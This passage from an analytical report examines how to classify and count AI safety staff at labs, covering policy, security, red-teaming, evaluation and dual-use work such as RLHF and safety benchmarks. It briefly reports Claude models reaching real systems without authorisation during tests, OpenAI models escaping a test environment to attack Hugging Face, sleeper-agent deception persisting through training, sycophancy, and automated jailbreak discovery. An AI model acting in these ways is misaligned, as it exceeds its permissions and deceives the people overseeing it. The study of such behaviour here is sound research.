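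Governance researchers study how companies, governments and the public should control AI. OpenAI's *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* gives the examples of developing ways for the public to influence a model's values and studying what happens when people treat AI as if it were human. People who do this work create new knowledge, so they count as researchers by the OECD's definition, and the work is clearly connected with safety. The narrow rule excludes most of them only because it requires technical research. Whether it excludes this team is uncertain, since OpenAI says the team tries to make vague policy problems technically tractable.

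The last kind of policy work is drafting safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's public statement of which dangerous abilities it will test for and what precautions it will take if a model has them. A system card is a report, normally published with a new model, on how the company tested the model and what safeguards it added.

OpenAI's *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems* would lead the writing of system cards. The editor would identify the main points in complicated technical material, decide which caveats readers need, and work with the researchers and testers who produced the findings. OpenAI lists the vacancy under "Marketing", but the editor would join the Trustworthy AI team, which has also advertised for a governance researcher. Having "Safety" in the job title or researchers on the team does not make the editor a researcher. The job is also more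 than marketing, because policymakers and independent experts rely on system cards to judge a model's risks.

Drafting a framework can involve more original thought, such as working out how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Staff who do that analysis are doing governance research, but a colleague who only writes up the company's decisions in clear English is not, even if both names appear on the document.

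The editor's department, Safety Systems, also advertises for a safety program manager, whose main task is to run the safety review process by bringing together information from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff (OpenAI, *Program Manager, Safety*). This posting and those above show that the department recruits machine-learning researchers, governance researchers, software engineers, policy writers, an editor and a program manager. An analyst who counts everyone in Safety Systems as a safety researcher is therefore using a broad rule, perhaps unintentionally.

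### David Robinson and Ryan Beiermeister

In early October 2026, David Robinson announced in an essay in The Atlantic that he had left OpenAI, and argued that AI companies need layers of safeguards like those of nuclear power plants. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he led transparency work on the company's safety team. *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, an AFP article published in Japan Today, reports from the essay that he oversaw the writing of safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

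Both accounts put Robinson's work squarely in the last kind of policy work. The headlines were less consistent. Japan Today's headline called him an "ex-OpenAI engineer", which nothing in the article supports. According to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and led the people who explained the models to interested outsiders. "Safety lead", the term in the public radio interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), is defensible but could make readers think he ran OpenAI's safety research. "Safety staffer", the term in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), is vaguer but more accurate.

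Robinson's resignation reduced OpenAI's safety staff by one under a broad rule that covers policy and documentation, but not under the narrow rule, by which he was never a safety researcher. His classification has no bearing on how seriously to take his warning. Someone who oversaw a dozen safety reports may well have had a wider view of the company's precautions than a researcher who spent the same years on one technique.

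Ryan Beiermeister's job was further from research. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, and the Wall Street Journal broke the story the following month. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* calls her a "Safety VP" in the headline but gives her actual title, vice president of product policy, in the text. TechSpot gives the same title. Futurism called her a "top safety executive" but explained that her team developed rules and safeguards for how people could use OpenAI's products. None of the three outlets describes a research job, though their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent reports would be, because all of them were following the Journal.

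The reason for Beiermeister's dismissal is disputed. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she called "absolutely false". She had also opposed the company's plan to allow adult content in ChatGPT, but OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

The argument over adult content was typical of her profession. TSPA's example of product policy is a rule on nudity that is stricter for advertisements than for the rest of a platform. A broad classification rule that covers usage policy would include Beiermeister and her team, but a narrow one would not. A rule based on catastrophic harm would also exclude them, unless some of the team wrote policy on subjects such as weapons.

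Someone who compiled a list of departing "safety researchers" from news coverage could easily include Coxon, Robinson and Beiermeister. None of them qualifies under the narrow rule, because Coxon's research wasn't on safety, and Robinson and Beiermeister worked on safety but didn't do technical research.

### The separate column for non-technical safety

McAleese's separate list for non-technical work has 45 organisations and 489 FTE.

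The non-technical list is worth keeping separate from the technical one. A funder who wants more interpretability research can't get it by hiring lobbyists, so a combined total would be of little use. The two groups have also grown differently. McAleese found that technical staff had increased roughly exponentially since 2010, by about 21% a year, while non-technical growth fitted a straight line well. The non-technical estimates are also less certain, because often only some of an organisation's staff work on AI safety and McAleese had to guess the fraction.

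The governance list has 10 FTE each for OpenAI and DeepMind but no entry for Anthropic, so adding the two lists together understates Anthropic's total relative to theirs. Neither list has a category for trust and safety. Both therefore omit the people who review flagged conversations at OpenAI, and their combined total is lower than a count under the broadest rule would be.

A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute that McAleese had listed at 25 FTE, raised a more basic objection. The commenter said the centre covers a very wide range of work on AI governance, ethics and the humanities, and thought perhaps a quarter of it was relevant to governing transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. That would reduce the entry to about 6 FTE. The commenter expected similar overcounting at other institutes with broad interests,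 such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that the estimate might be too high and offered to lower it.

The objection depends on which harms the column is supposed to cover. The commenter was explicitly concerned with transformative AI. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, many of the remaining three quarters might qualify, as long as they study how to prevent harm from AI. But whichever harms an analyst chooses, the same discount could apply inside a lab. A policy team may spend much of its time on copyright or energy supply, so its headcount could overstate how many people work on safety policy.

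"Non-technical" is an awkward label as well. The commenter's non-technical quarter included much of a group that mainly tests and benchmarks AI systems and uses the results to advise policymakers. Their daily work was technical, and they had some of the strongest claims to be counted as AI safety staff.

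## Security, red-teaming and evaluation staff

Testing, red-teaming and security are among the technical jobs that analysts could reasonably include in a count of safety researchers or leave out. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Security causes the most confusion because labs use the word for three quite different jobs.

| Job | Who or what might do harm | What one person might do | Narrow rule |
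| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company security | Thieves, intruders and dishonest employees | Control who can reach the model's weights | Out |
| Misuse prevention | People who use the model | Investigate accounts that use the model for espionage | Out, except for some research on new safeguards |
| Research on the model as a threat | The model itself | Study whether a model would sabotage its developer's work | In |

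Anthropic's *Security* news page lists a statement on cryptography, a report by the company's Threat Intelligence team on malicious users, and an account of Claude models that reached real computer systems during tests. An outsider who learns only that someone "works in security" at Anthropic can't tell which of these kinds of work the person does.

Anthropic distinguishes these kinds of work more clearly in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. As of October 2026, the roadmap uses "Security" for preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of the company's models, "Safeguards" for preventing dangerous use of them, and "Alignment" for ensuring that they don't cause harm on their own. But some work falls into more than one category. One goal, labeled "cross-cutting", is to keep central records of all critical AI development inside the company and have AI search them for signs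 of trouble caused by outside attackers, employees or models.

A single incident can also involve more than one of these jobs. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were deliberately running without their usual safeguards, and a mistake in another company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Under the narrow rule, a researcher who works out why a model carried on outside the test environment counts, because that is alignment research, but an engineer who makes sure test environments are sealed does not, because that is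 company security.

### The case for counting company security

A lab's filters, monitors and account bans only work on the systems it uses to serve the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that a thief who copied the weights could bypass all of these by running the model on other computers. The stolen model would still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but Anthropic thinks further training could probably remove this behavior easily. So even a lab with excellent safeguards relies on its security staff to prevent theft of the weights.

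Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, treats theft and misuse as parallel routes to catastrophe. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither use of the product nor theft of the weights will make it significantly more likely that individuals or small teams cause a catastrophe. It is hard to see why preventing misuse would count as safety work if preventing theft does not.

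This is a good argument for including security staff in a broad count of safety staff, but it doesn't make them safety researchers. A lab's filters also depend on people who maintain the servers, and their work isn't called safety research. Most company security also applies established practice, as Anthropic says of many of its own measures. A bank needs much the same protection against infected laptops and stolen passwords.

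Some security staff do create new knowledge. By October 2026 Anthropic had built a prototype of its main work under extreme security, largely to find out how much productivity it would lose, and another that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. The people who designed these prototypes are researchers by the OECD's test. Delaney and colleagues would still leave them out, because they excluded work on making models harder to steal. An analyst could make an exception for the output checks, which are meant to detect tampering with the model, but reporting security research on a separate line would be simpler.

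Anthropic has used a broader rule. Its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* lists Security and Trust & Safety alongside Alignment and Interpretability among the teams driving the company's research on these risks.

### Anthropic's figure for security staff

Anthropic stated in May 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked in "security and security-adjacent roles". It gave the figure when it introduced its ASL-3 protections, which are safeguards and security measures for models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. In its standard, Anthropic had anticipated that 5–10% of employees would need to be "dedicated to security".

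The two descriptions don't quite match. Anthropic doesn't explain what makes a role "security-adjacent", and someone in such a role may not be dedicated to security. This matters because the result was only 0.2 percentage points from the bottom of the range, which would be two employees in a company of 1,000.

The figure also covers much more than guarding weights, which Anthropic describes as only one part of a security programme that includes cloud infrastructure, customer data and other intellectual property. Anthropic gives no breakdown, so an analyst can't use the percentage to work out how many people guard against a catastrophic theft. The figure doesn't appear to include the people who build filters against misuse, since Anthropic covers their work in a separate part of the same document.

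Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and was growing quickly, so 5.2% probably meant at least 49 people. The same share of its 5,300 employees in September 2026 would be about 276, though the proportion may have changed since. Both numbers are large compared with McAleese's estimate of 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind combined. Adding company security staff to a count of safety researchers may therefore produce a total that mostly reflects how many security engineers the lab employs.

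### Red-teaming as a check, a service or research

Red-teaming began as a security practice, and its practitioners do several kinds of work. Anthropic advertised for a *Staff Red Team Specialist, Safeguards* to find vulnerabilities across its products before malicious users can exploit them. The main result of this work is a list of faults for colleagues to fix, so the narrow rule would normally exclude the job, however much skill it takes.

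A lab can also buy red-teaming from outside. Anthropic hires specialists to simulate attacks on its infrastructure and products. It has also worked with the security company HackerOne on a bug bounty, which pays people who report weaknesses. Hundreds of people have taken part in Anthropic's bounties, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. They aren't the lab's research staff, and counting them would add more people than McAleese found on the technical safety teams of all three companies.

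Outside testers can matter a great deal to a lab's decisions. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, some of its external red-teaming partners reported that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before. Anthropic mentioned this when explaining why it was introducing stronger protections. A count of Anthropic's staff would not include the work it commissioned from these testers.

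Red-teaming is research when it produces a method or finding that is useful beyond the product being tested. A simple check is whether the results would still be worth reading after the company had withdrawn the model.

By this test, Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team did research from its start in early 2024. Its leader explained in *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that its job was to attack the company's own alignment techniques and evaluations and to show by experiment how they could fail. The team grew out of a paper on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively and that stayed deceptive through safety training. That finding shows a weakness in safety training generally, so it would matter even if nobody used those models again. The team had three members when it was announced, and all of them would count under the narrow rule.

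In 2025 Anthropic introduced its Safeguards Research Team, naming a leader and nine members. Their topics included jailbreak resistance, automated red-teaming, and monitoring models for misuse and misalignment. The broader Safeguards organisation builds infrastructure, puts safety mechanisms into operation and maintains user policies. Because Anthropic published the ten names, an outsider can count these researchers separately from the rest of the organisation.

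The same tool can serve both research and product checks. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of outperforming all its bounty participants combined at finding jailbreaks, which it called "a research problem". It then built an automated system and compared it with bounties it had run between April and September on its filters against biological weapons. The comparison covered 8 questions on each of 3 generations of filters. Anthropic reports that the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. The system took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

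The people who invented that system were doing research, while an engineer who now runs it on each new filter is doing a product check. If such systems spread, a lab could do far more red-teaming with fewer red-teamers, so a drop in headcount would be weak evidence that the lab was putting in less effort.

### Running a test and designing one

Evaluators' jobs vary in a similar way. Some run a fixed set of tests on every new model and report the scores, which makes them technicians by the OECD's definition. Others are researchers because they work out which abilities would be dangerous, how to test for them safely, and what a given score implies about real-world harm.

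Running a test can take more judgement than it seems to, because a model may score badly either because it lacks an ability or because the tester gave it poor tools. Only the first explanation is reassuring. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025) describes jobs for people who "build and run" evaluations, help to design them, build secure environments for them, and write software that gets the best possible performance out of a model. Heaton, a member of the team, expected these people to spend half their time engineering and half thinking about questions such as how a model might copy itself. Many of them would qualify as researchers, but someone who only operated the finished software would not.

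The same team had small groups researching autonomy, biological security and cybersecurity. Heaton lists threat modelling (working out how a model could cause a catastrophe and which abilities it would need), designing evaluations, running large experiments and predicting when abilities will emerge. This is research by any reasonable definition. The job titles don't follow the division exactly, since Anthropic advertised for research engineers both to run evaluations and to research biological security.

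OpenAI makes similar distinctions in its job advertisements. In one, it seeks a research engineer to be responsible for the scientific validity of its tests for dangerous capabilities and to design new ones. In another, it describes a data scientist's job as going "beyond 'running evals'" to include improving safeguards and building systems that detect problems early. The engineer meets the narrow rule fairly easily. The data scientist is harder to classify, since building a monitoring system may or may not involve a new method.

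New tests are needed partly because old ones stop being informative. After releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed one of its capability thresholds, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. If a lab kept the staff who run tests but lost everyone who could design better ones, it might still appear to have enough evaluation staff for some time after its evaluations had stopped being informative.

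Some evaluators belong to alignment teams. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists "evaluation and oversight" as one of the team's two areas of work. This area includes testing whether models stay honest and harmless in many situations. An analyst who classifies staff by team name will count someone on the Alignment team who tests for honesty, but might leave out someone on the Frontier Red Team who tests for knowledge of biological weapons, although both may design equally difficult experiments.

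### The Frontier Red Team and Preparedness

These two teams are often treated as evaluation teams, but their published descriptions cover several kinds of work.

The Frontier Red Team had 11 people in December 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised on Ben's Bites. In February 2025 Heaton called it a technical research team "embedded inside both Anthropic's policy and research organizations". An analyst who sorted staff by department could therefore classify the whole team as policy staff and omit all 11 from a count of safety researchers.

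In March 2025, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team mainly measured model capabilities. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), published that month, drew on a year of testing across four model releases. It concluded that models were approaching or exceeding undergraduate-level skill in cybersecurity and had expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, but still fell short of Anthropic's thresholds for substantially higher risk to national security. This is a research finding because it describes a trend across several models, whereas a score for one model may be only a product check.

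By November 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team was also developing defences. On its *Frontier Red Team* page, the company describes the team's mission as producing evidence of emerging risks and "prototyping defenses against them". Recent projects include using Claude to prove security properties of more than 100 open-source software libraries, advancing a type of cryptographic proof, and explaining where a decades-old cryptographic standard came from.

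All of this is research, but its connection to AI safety varies. The software proofs could protect people against attackers who use AI, but Delaney and colleagues would class that as making society more resilient and therefore exclude it. The history of the cryptographic standard is evidence of what Claude can do and has little to do with alignment. An analyst using the narrow rule could no longer safely count the whole team and would need to know which projects each member works on.

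OpenAI's Preparedness team had a similarly mixed job. In an advertisement for a researcher, OpenAI divided the team's work into measurement (monitoring and predicting what models can do), mitigation (making sure safeguards, alignment tools and security measures would be ready for extreme threats) and coordination (maintaining the Preparedness Framework and working with other staff to meet its targets). Someone who developed new safeguards for this team would usually count as a safety researcher under the narrow rule, but someone who only coordinated would not.

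In December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a new leader for its Preparedness team. Its *Head of Preparedness* advertisement described a "small, high-impact team" whose head would direct its technical strategy, evaluations, threat models and safeguards. The head would count as a researcher because the job involves managing scientific work. According to Fortune (2025), an earlier head, Aleksander Madry, had moved in 2024 to a job related to AI reasoning. His move would have reduced a count of safety staff by one without changing the company's total headcount.

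### Whether measuring a danger counts as safety research

The case for counting evaluators as safety researchers is that a lab can't guard against a danger it doesn't know about. Someone who finds out that a model can help with a biological weapon has learned something essential about its safety, even if a colleague builds the safeguards.

A sceptic could object that measuring a danger doesn't reduce it, since a model that does alarmingly well on a weapons test is just as capable afterwards. OpenAI's division between measurement and mitigation implies this, as did its chief executive, Sam Altman, when he announced the search for a head of Preparedness. He wrote that the company had "a strong foundation of measuring growing capabilities" but needed a better understanding of how people could abuse them and how to limit the harm, as quoted in *OpenAI looks to hire a new Head of Preparedness*.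 Tests can even create danger. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during evaluation, and OpenAI models under evaluation escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

People who want to include evaluators can reply that release decisions depend on evaluators' findings. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because the model's results were clearly better than its predecessor's and the company could no longer rule out that the model needed those protections. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4's smaller improvements didn't approach the threshold.

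Anthropic had already decided to use the stronger protections on its next, most advanced model, whether or not tests showed that they were necessary. It made that decision partly because the previous model had improved on tests related to biological weapons. Testing therefore did influence the outcome, but one model earlier than one might think from the announcement.

In a more recent case, OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August 2026 after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached what it called a critical threshold, as reported in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). That finding depended on measuring the model's capabilities, but the credit is harder to assign because OpenAI hadn't said who made the decision, and the Financial Times had reported that the company disbanded the Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

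People who test what a model can do may also supply most of the evidence that it is safe. For models with access to sensitive systems, Anthropic recommends that developers argue that the models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It accepts that this argument may at first rely heavily on limits to what the models can do.

The reply is convincing only where a bad result would change what the company does. Anthropic's commitments on this became more conditional in 2026. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised precautions that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors did. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following unilaterally. If another lab ignored its evaluators altogether, their work would not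 reduce risk.

That would be a serious failing in the lab, but it is a poor reason to reclassify its evaluators, just as an alignment researcher should still count as one when a method fails. A narrow rule should include people who design tests of dangerous behaviour or capabilities, or who draw new findings from the results. Staff who only run existing tests belong in a broader count. The choice is less clear when a test also helps a product team improve the model.

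## Safety titles on work that mostly improves capabilities

Many people with safety titles do work that also improves the product, and for some this is nearly all of their work. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers who worried about misaligned AI helped develop RLHF, and it later helped turn language models into a mass-market product.

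### How human feedback trains a model

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Someone has to write the rule that assigns the reward. This is easy for a video game with a score but hard for a task like scrambling an egg, and a program may satisfy a badly written rule without doing what anyone wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the written rule with one that a neural network learns from people.

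Their method runs three processes at once. The program acts in its environment and learns to earn as much reward as possible from a second network, the reward model. People watch pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and choose the one they prefer. Training then adjusts the reward model to fit their choices, using the formula

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

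where R(A) is the total reward the model predicts for clip A. If the totals are 2 for A and 1 for B, the model expects people to choose A about 73% of the time. When people keep choosing B, training lowers the prediction for A and raises it for B.

People had to judge less than 1% of what the program did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which would be very hard to specify in a formula, from about an hour of feedback. People had to keep making comparisons during training, because otherwise the program could exploit the reward model's mistakes.

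"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, had both a safety purpose and a capabilities purpose from the beginning. The researchers thought that communicating people's real objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards addressing concerns about misalignment. They also hoped that handling goals that are hard to specify would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL".

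OpenAI's Alignment team then applied it to GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict the next word on web pages. Predicting text is different from following instructions, and GPT-3 often ignored what users asked for. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the team hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

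1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. This used 33,000 prompts.
3. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to score higher with the reward model.

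The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on one test and produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased. It also did worse on some standard tests, such as translation from French. The team called this drop an "alignment tax" and largely removed it by mixing in some of the original training.

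The rest of the industry took an interest in InstructGPT because contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (learned numbers) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post from the time, recommended the work even to "purely capabilities focused folks" for this reason. The post overstated the result by calling the two models' performance equal, since the contractors were judging how well answers suited a request, not how much each model knew. But how well an assistant answers requests is most of what matters to a company selling one. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT later that year.

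An outsider counting safety researchers in 2022 would reasonably have included the team behind InstructGPT, because it was called Alignment and worked on an alignment topic. But the same training runs made the model both less toxic and easier to sell, so the outsider couldn't have told from the team's name or a member's job title how much of the work was for safety.

### Which safety topics also serve the product

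Human feedback was also the largest topic among the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues sorted, which come from the same period. To predict what companies would study next, Delaney and colleagues also considered how each topic might affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its models. Their views on usefulness come to roughly this:

| Topic | Papers | Likely benefit to the product |
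| --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Large, since models become much more helpful |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Indirect, since models that people understand are easier to improve |
| Robustness | 10 | Allows higher-stakes uses, sometimes at a cost in peak performance |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Can teach developers how to get more out of a model |
| Honesty | 3 | Large, since users get fewer false answers |
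| Power-seeking | 3 | Possibly negative, since it may limit what agents can do |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little in the near future |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little, except that a company can release the model in more settings |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Little |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Some, since agents need to cooperate |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | Little, except that a company can use the model in more settings |

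The top five rows contain 72 of the 80 papers, so nine-tenths of the labs' published safety research was on topics that could plausibly also help the business. This judgement applies to whole topics, and individual papers vary. Within human feedback, for example, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour ready-to-use techniques over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge.

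The true share could be even higher. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies may not publish safety research that also makes models more capable, because competitors could use it.

These figures are now out of date, and later counts use different categories. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers January 2020 to March 2025 and classes 255 of 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI, about 20%, as safety and reliability research. Alignment and testing again dominated, and there was little work on the safety of AI agents.

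### How closely safety benchmarks track capability

When a safety team's work is hard to separate from capabilities work, benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, might offer a way to judge it by its results. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything that general capability doesn't already explain. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

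They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. They converted the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning to a common scale, then used the weighted combination that varied most between models as the score. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, 0% means there is no relation, and a negative number means that more capable models tend to look less safe.

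| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Very hard science questions, also used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
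| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so TruthfulQA correlates more closely with general capability than two capability tests typically do with each other. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. A company could improve its scores on these benchmarks by training a bigger model, without any help from its safety staff.

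The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Of two common measures of calibration, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

These correlations compare different models, so they don't show what any one researcher achieved. A researcher might change only how one model is trained to handle misconceptions, and make it more truthful without making it better at anything else. That would be a safety improvement even though TruthfulQA mostly tracks capability across models. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can hold the model constant, but reply that norms for doing so have historically been weak, because others soon use a popular benchmark to compare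 whole models. That is a good reason to distrust a company's safety scores, but a weaker reason to reclassify the people who work on the problem.

The negative correlations show that safety doesn't always improve as models do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design weapons. Staff who work on problems that get worse with capability are less likely to be doing capabilities work labeled as safety.

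Newer studies support the main finding, with some complications. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another, but for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was strongly negative. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and whether they refuse harmless ones, were notable exceptions.

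Desai and colleagues' clearest example is accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for a commercial model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it misread the passage, and they found that BBQ accuracy tracks reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests. A lab's bias score could therefore improve because its pretraining team built a model that reasons better.

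The link between safety and capability looks weaker for AI agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behaviour as agents. Across about 20 models, knowledge scores had a correlation of 60% with success on customer-service tasks, −44% with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 8% with resisting jailbreaks. With about 40 models, the last two correlations changed to −16% and 34%, so neither is strong evidence. But models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety between companies, which would be surprising if safety were only a by-product of capability.

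### Three tests for dual-use work

Analysts can't use benchmarks to sort the staff, so they need another way to classify dual-use research, which here means research that makes a model both safer and more capable or more useful. People have proposed or at least relied on three tests.

Under a test of main intent, such as Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey definition, a project is safety research if its primary aim is to reduce risk. People can apply the test while the work is going on, but it is easy to abuse. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people treat research as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher released it. They argue that some of this work would pass for an ordinary capabilities paper if it had a different framing and different authors.

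Ren and colleagues prefer a test of relative effect. They want safety research to produce "differential safety progress", which means improving a model's safety more than its other properties. Unlike a plain test of effect, this would exclude most pretraining, and it gives an analyst something to measure. A method that halves successful jailbreaks and leaves coding ability unchanged passes, while one that improves both by the same amount doesn't. But like any test of effect, it works better for finished methods than for people.

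The remaining test is whether the company would have done the work anyway for profit. If so, the safety team may have added little to what the product team would soon have done. Delaney and colleagues' study of incentives was meant to help funders with a similar question. However, outsiders can't observe what a company would have done. Under a strict version of the test, if customers began to demand honest models, everyone researching honesty would also stop counting as a safety researcher, even though their work hadn't changed.

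The answers can also change over time, as they did for RLHF. In 2017 it was an experiment with simulated robots and Atari games, and many machine-learning researchers thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. It had a plausible safety purpose and no obvious customer. Today any company that sells a chatbot has a commercial reason to improve RLHF. A researcher who worked on it under the same job title throughout would have passed the profit test at first and failed it later.

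The intent of a person's current project is the most practical of the three tests for counting staff, provided the analyst judges it by what the person studies, not by the team's name. Evidence of relative effect can correct a misleading description. The profit test is most useful as a warning, and an analyst can list people who fail it on a separate dual-use line and still count them.

### Post-training, oversight, interpretability and character

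Post-training staff are capabilities staff by default, because the company has to turn its base model into a usable assistant whether or not anyone worries about risk. Those who work mainly on making models resist jailbreaks or deceive less can reasonably be counted as exceptions. Staff who work on refusals are harder to classify. Desai and colleagues found that models that are good at refusing harmful requests also tend to refuse too many harmless ones. Someone who adjusts refusals may spend one month making the model more cautious and the next making it less so, and only the first month's work looks like safety work.

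Supporting jobs can be just as ambiguous. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours once removed a lab's software engineer vacancy on a "human data" team from its job board because the work looked potentially more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement. Such a team may collect the human judgements used in RLHF, and an engineer there could be building the same tool for safety researchers and for the people who train the next product.

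Scalable oversight is the most contested of these areas. It has a clear safety purpose, because a person who can't check a model's code can't tell whether the model has hidden something in it. But a lab also needs reliable feedback to train models on tasks too hard for its contractors to judge. Ren and colleagues think many of the methods are repackaged ways of improving question answering, and that people increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for work on mathematical performance.

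The high correlation between general capabilities and scores on GPQA and QuALITY is weaker evidence than it looks that research using these benchmarks mostly improves capabilities. Researchers choose difficult questions for oversight experiments so that the human judge can't look up or work out the answer. The experiments test whether the judge reaches the truth with the method's help, and a model's own score on the questions doesn't measure that. When classifying a researcher, it is more useful to check whether their experiments include a model that might mislead its supervisor. Someone who studies how a weak judge can catch a strong model's false arguments belongs in a narrow count, but someone who builds a better grader for mathematics problems so that the next model solves more of them probably doesn't.

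Interpretability is easier to classify as safety research. Delaney and colleagues expect that understanding models will help companies improve them, but they describe the economic benefit as indirect and hard to predict. A company that wanted only better products would have more reliable ways to spend the money. Ren and colleagues didn't test interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so there is little evidence on whether it improves safety more than capabilities. Until there is more, an analyst can classify an interpretability team by the purpose for which the lab set it up.

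Labs also employ people to shape a model's character, meaning its values, tone and habits. Making an assistant warmer or funnier is product work, because customers stay with an assistant they find pleasant. Teaching it to disagree with a user who is wrong is more plausibly safety work. Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models were more sycophantic, so making models bigger is unlikely to solve the problem, and companies may have a reason to leave it unsolved if users enjoy flattery. One person may well do both jobs, and could then be classified only by the share of time spent on each.

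### Whether safety staff sped up the race

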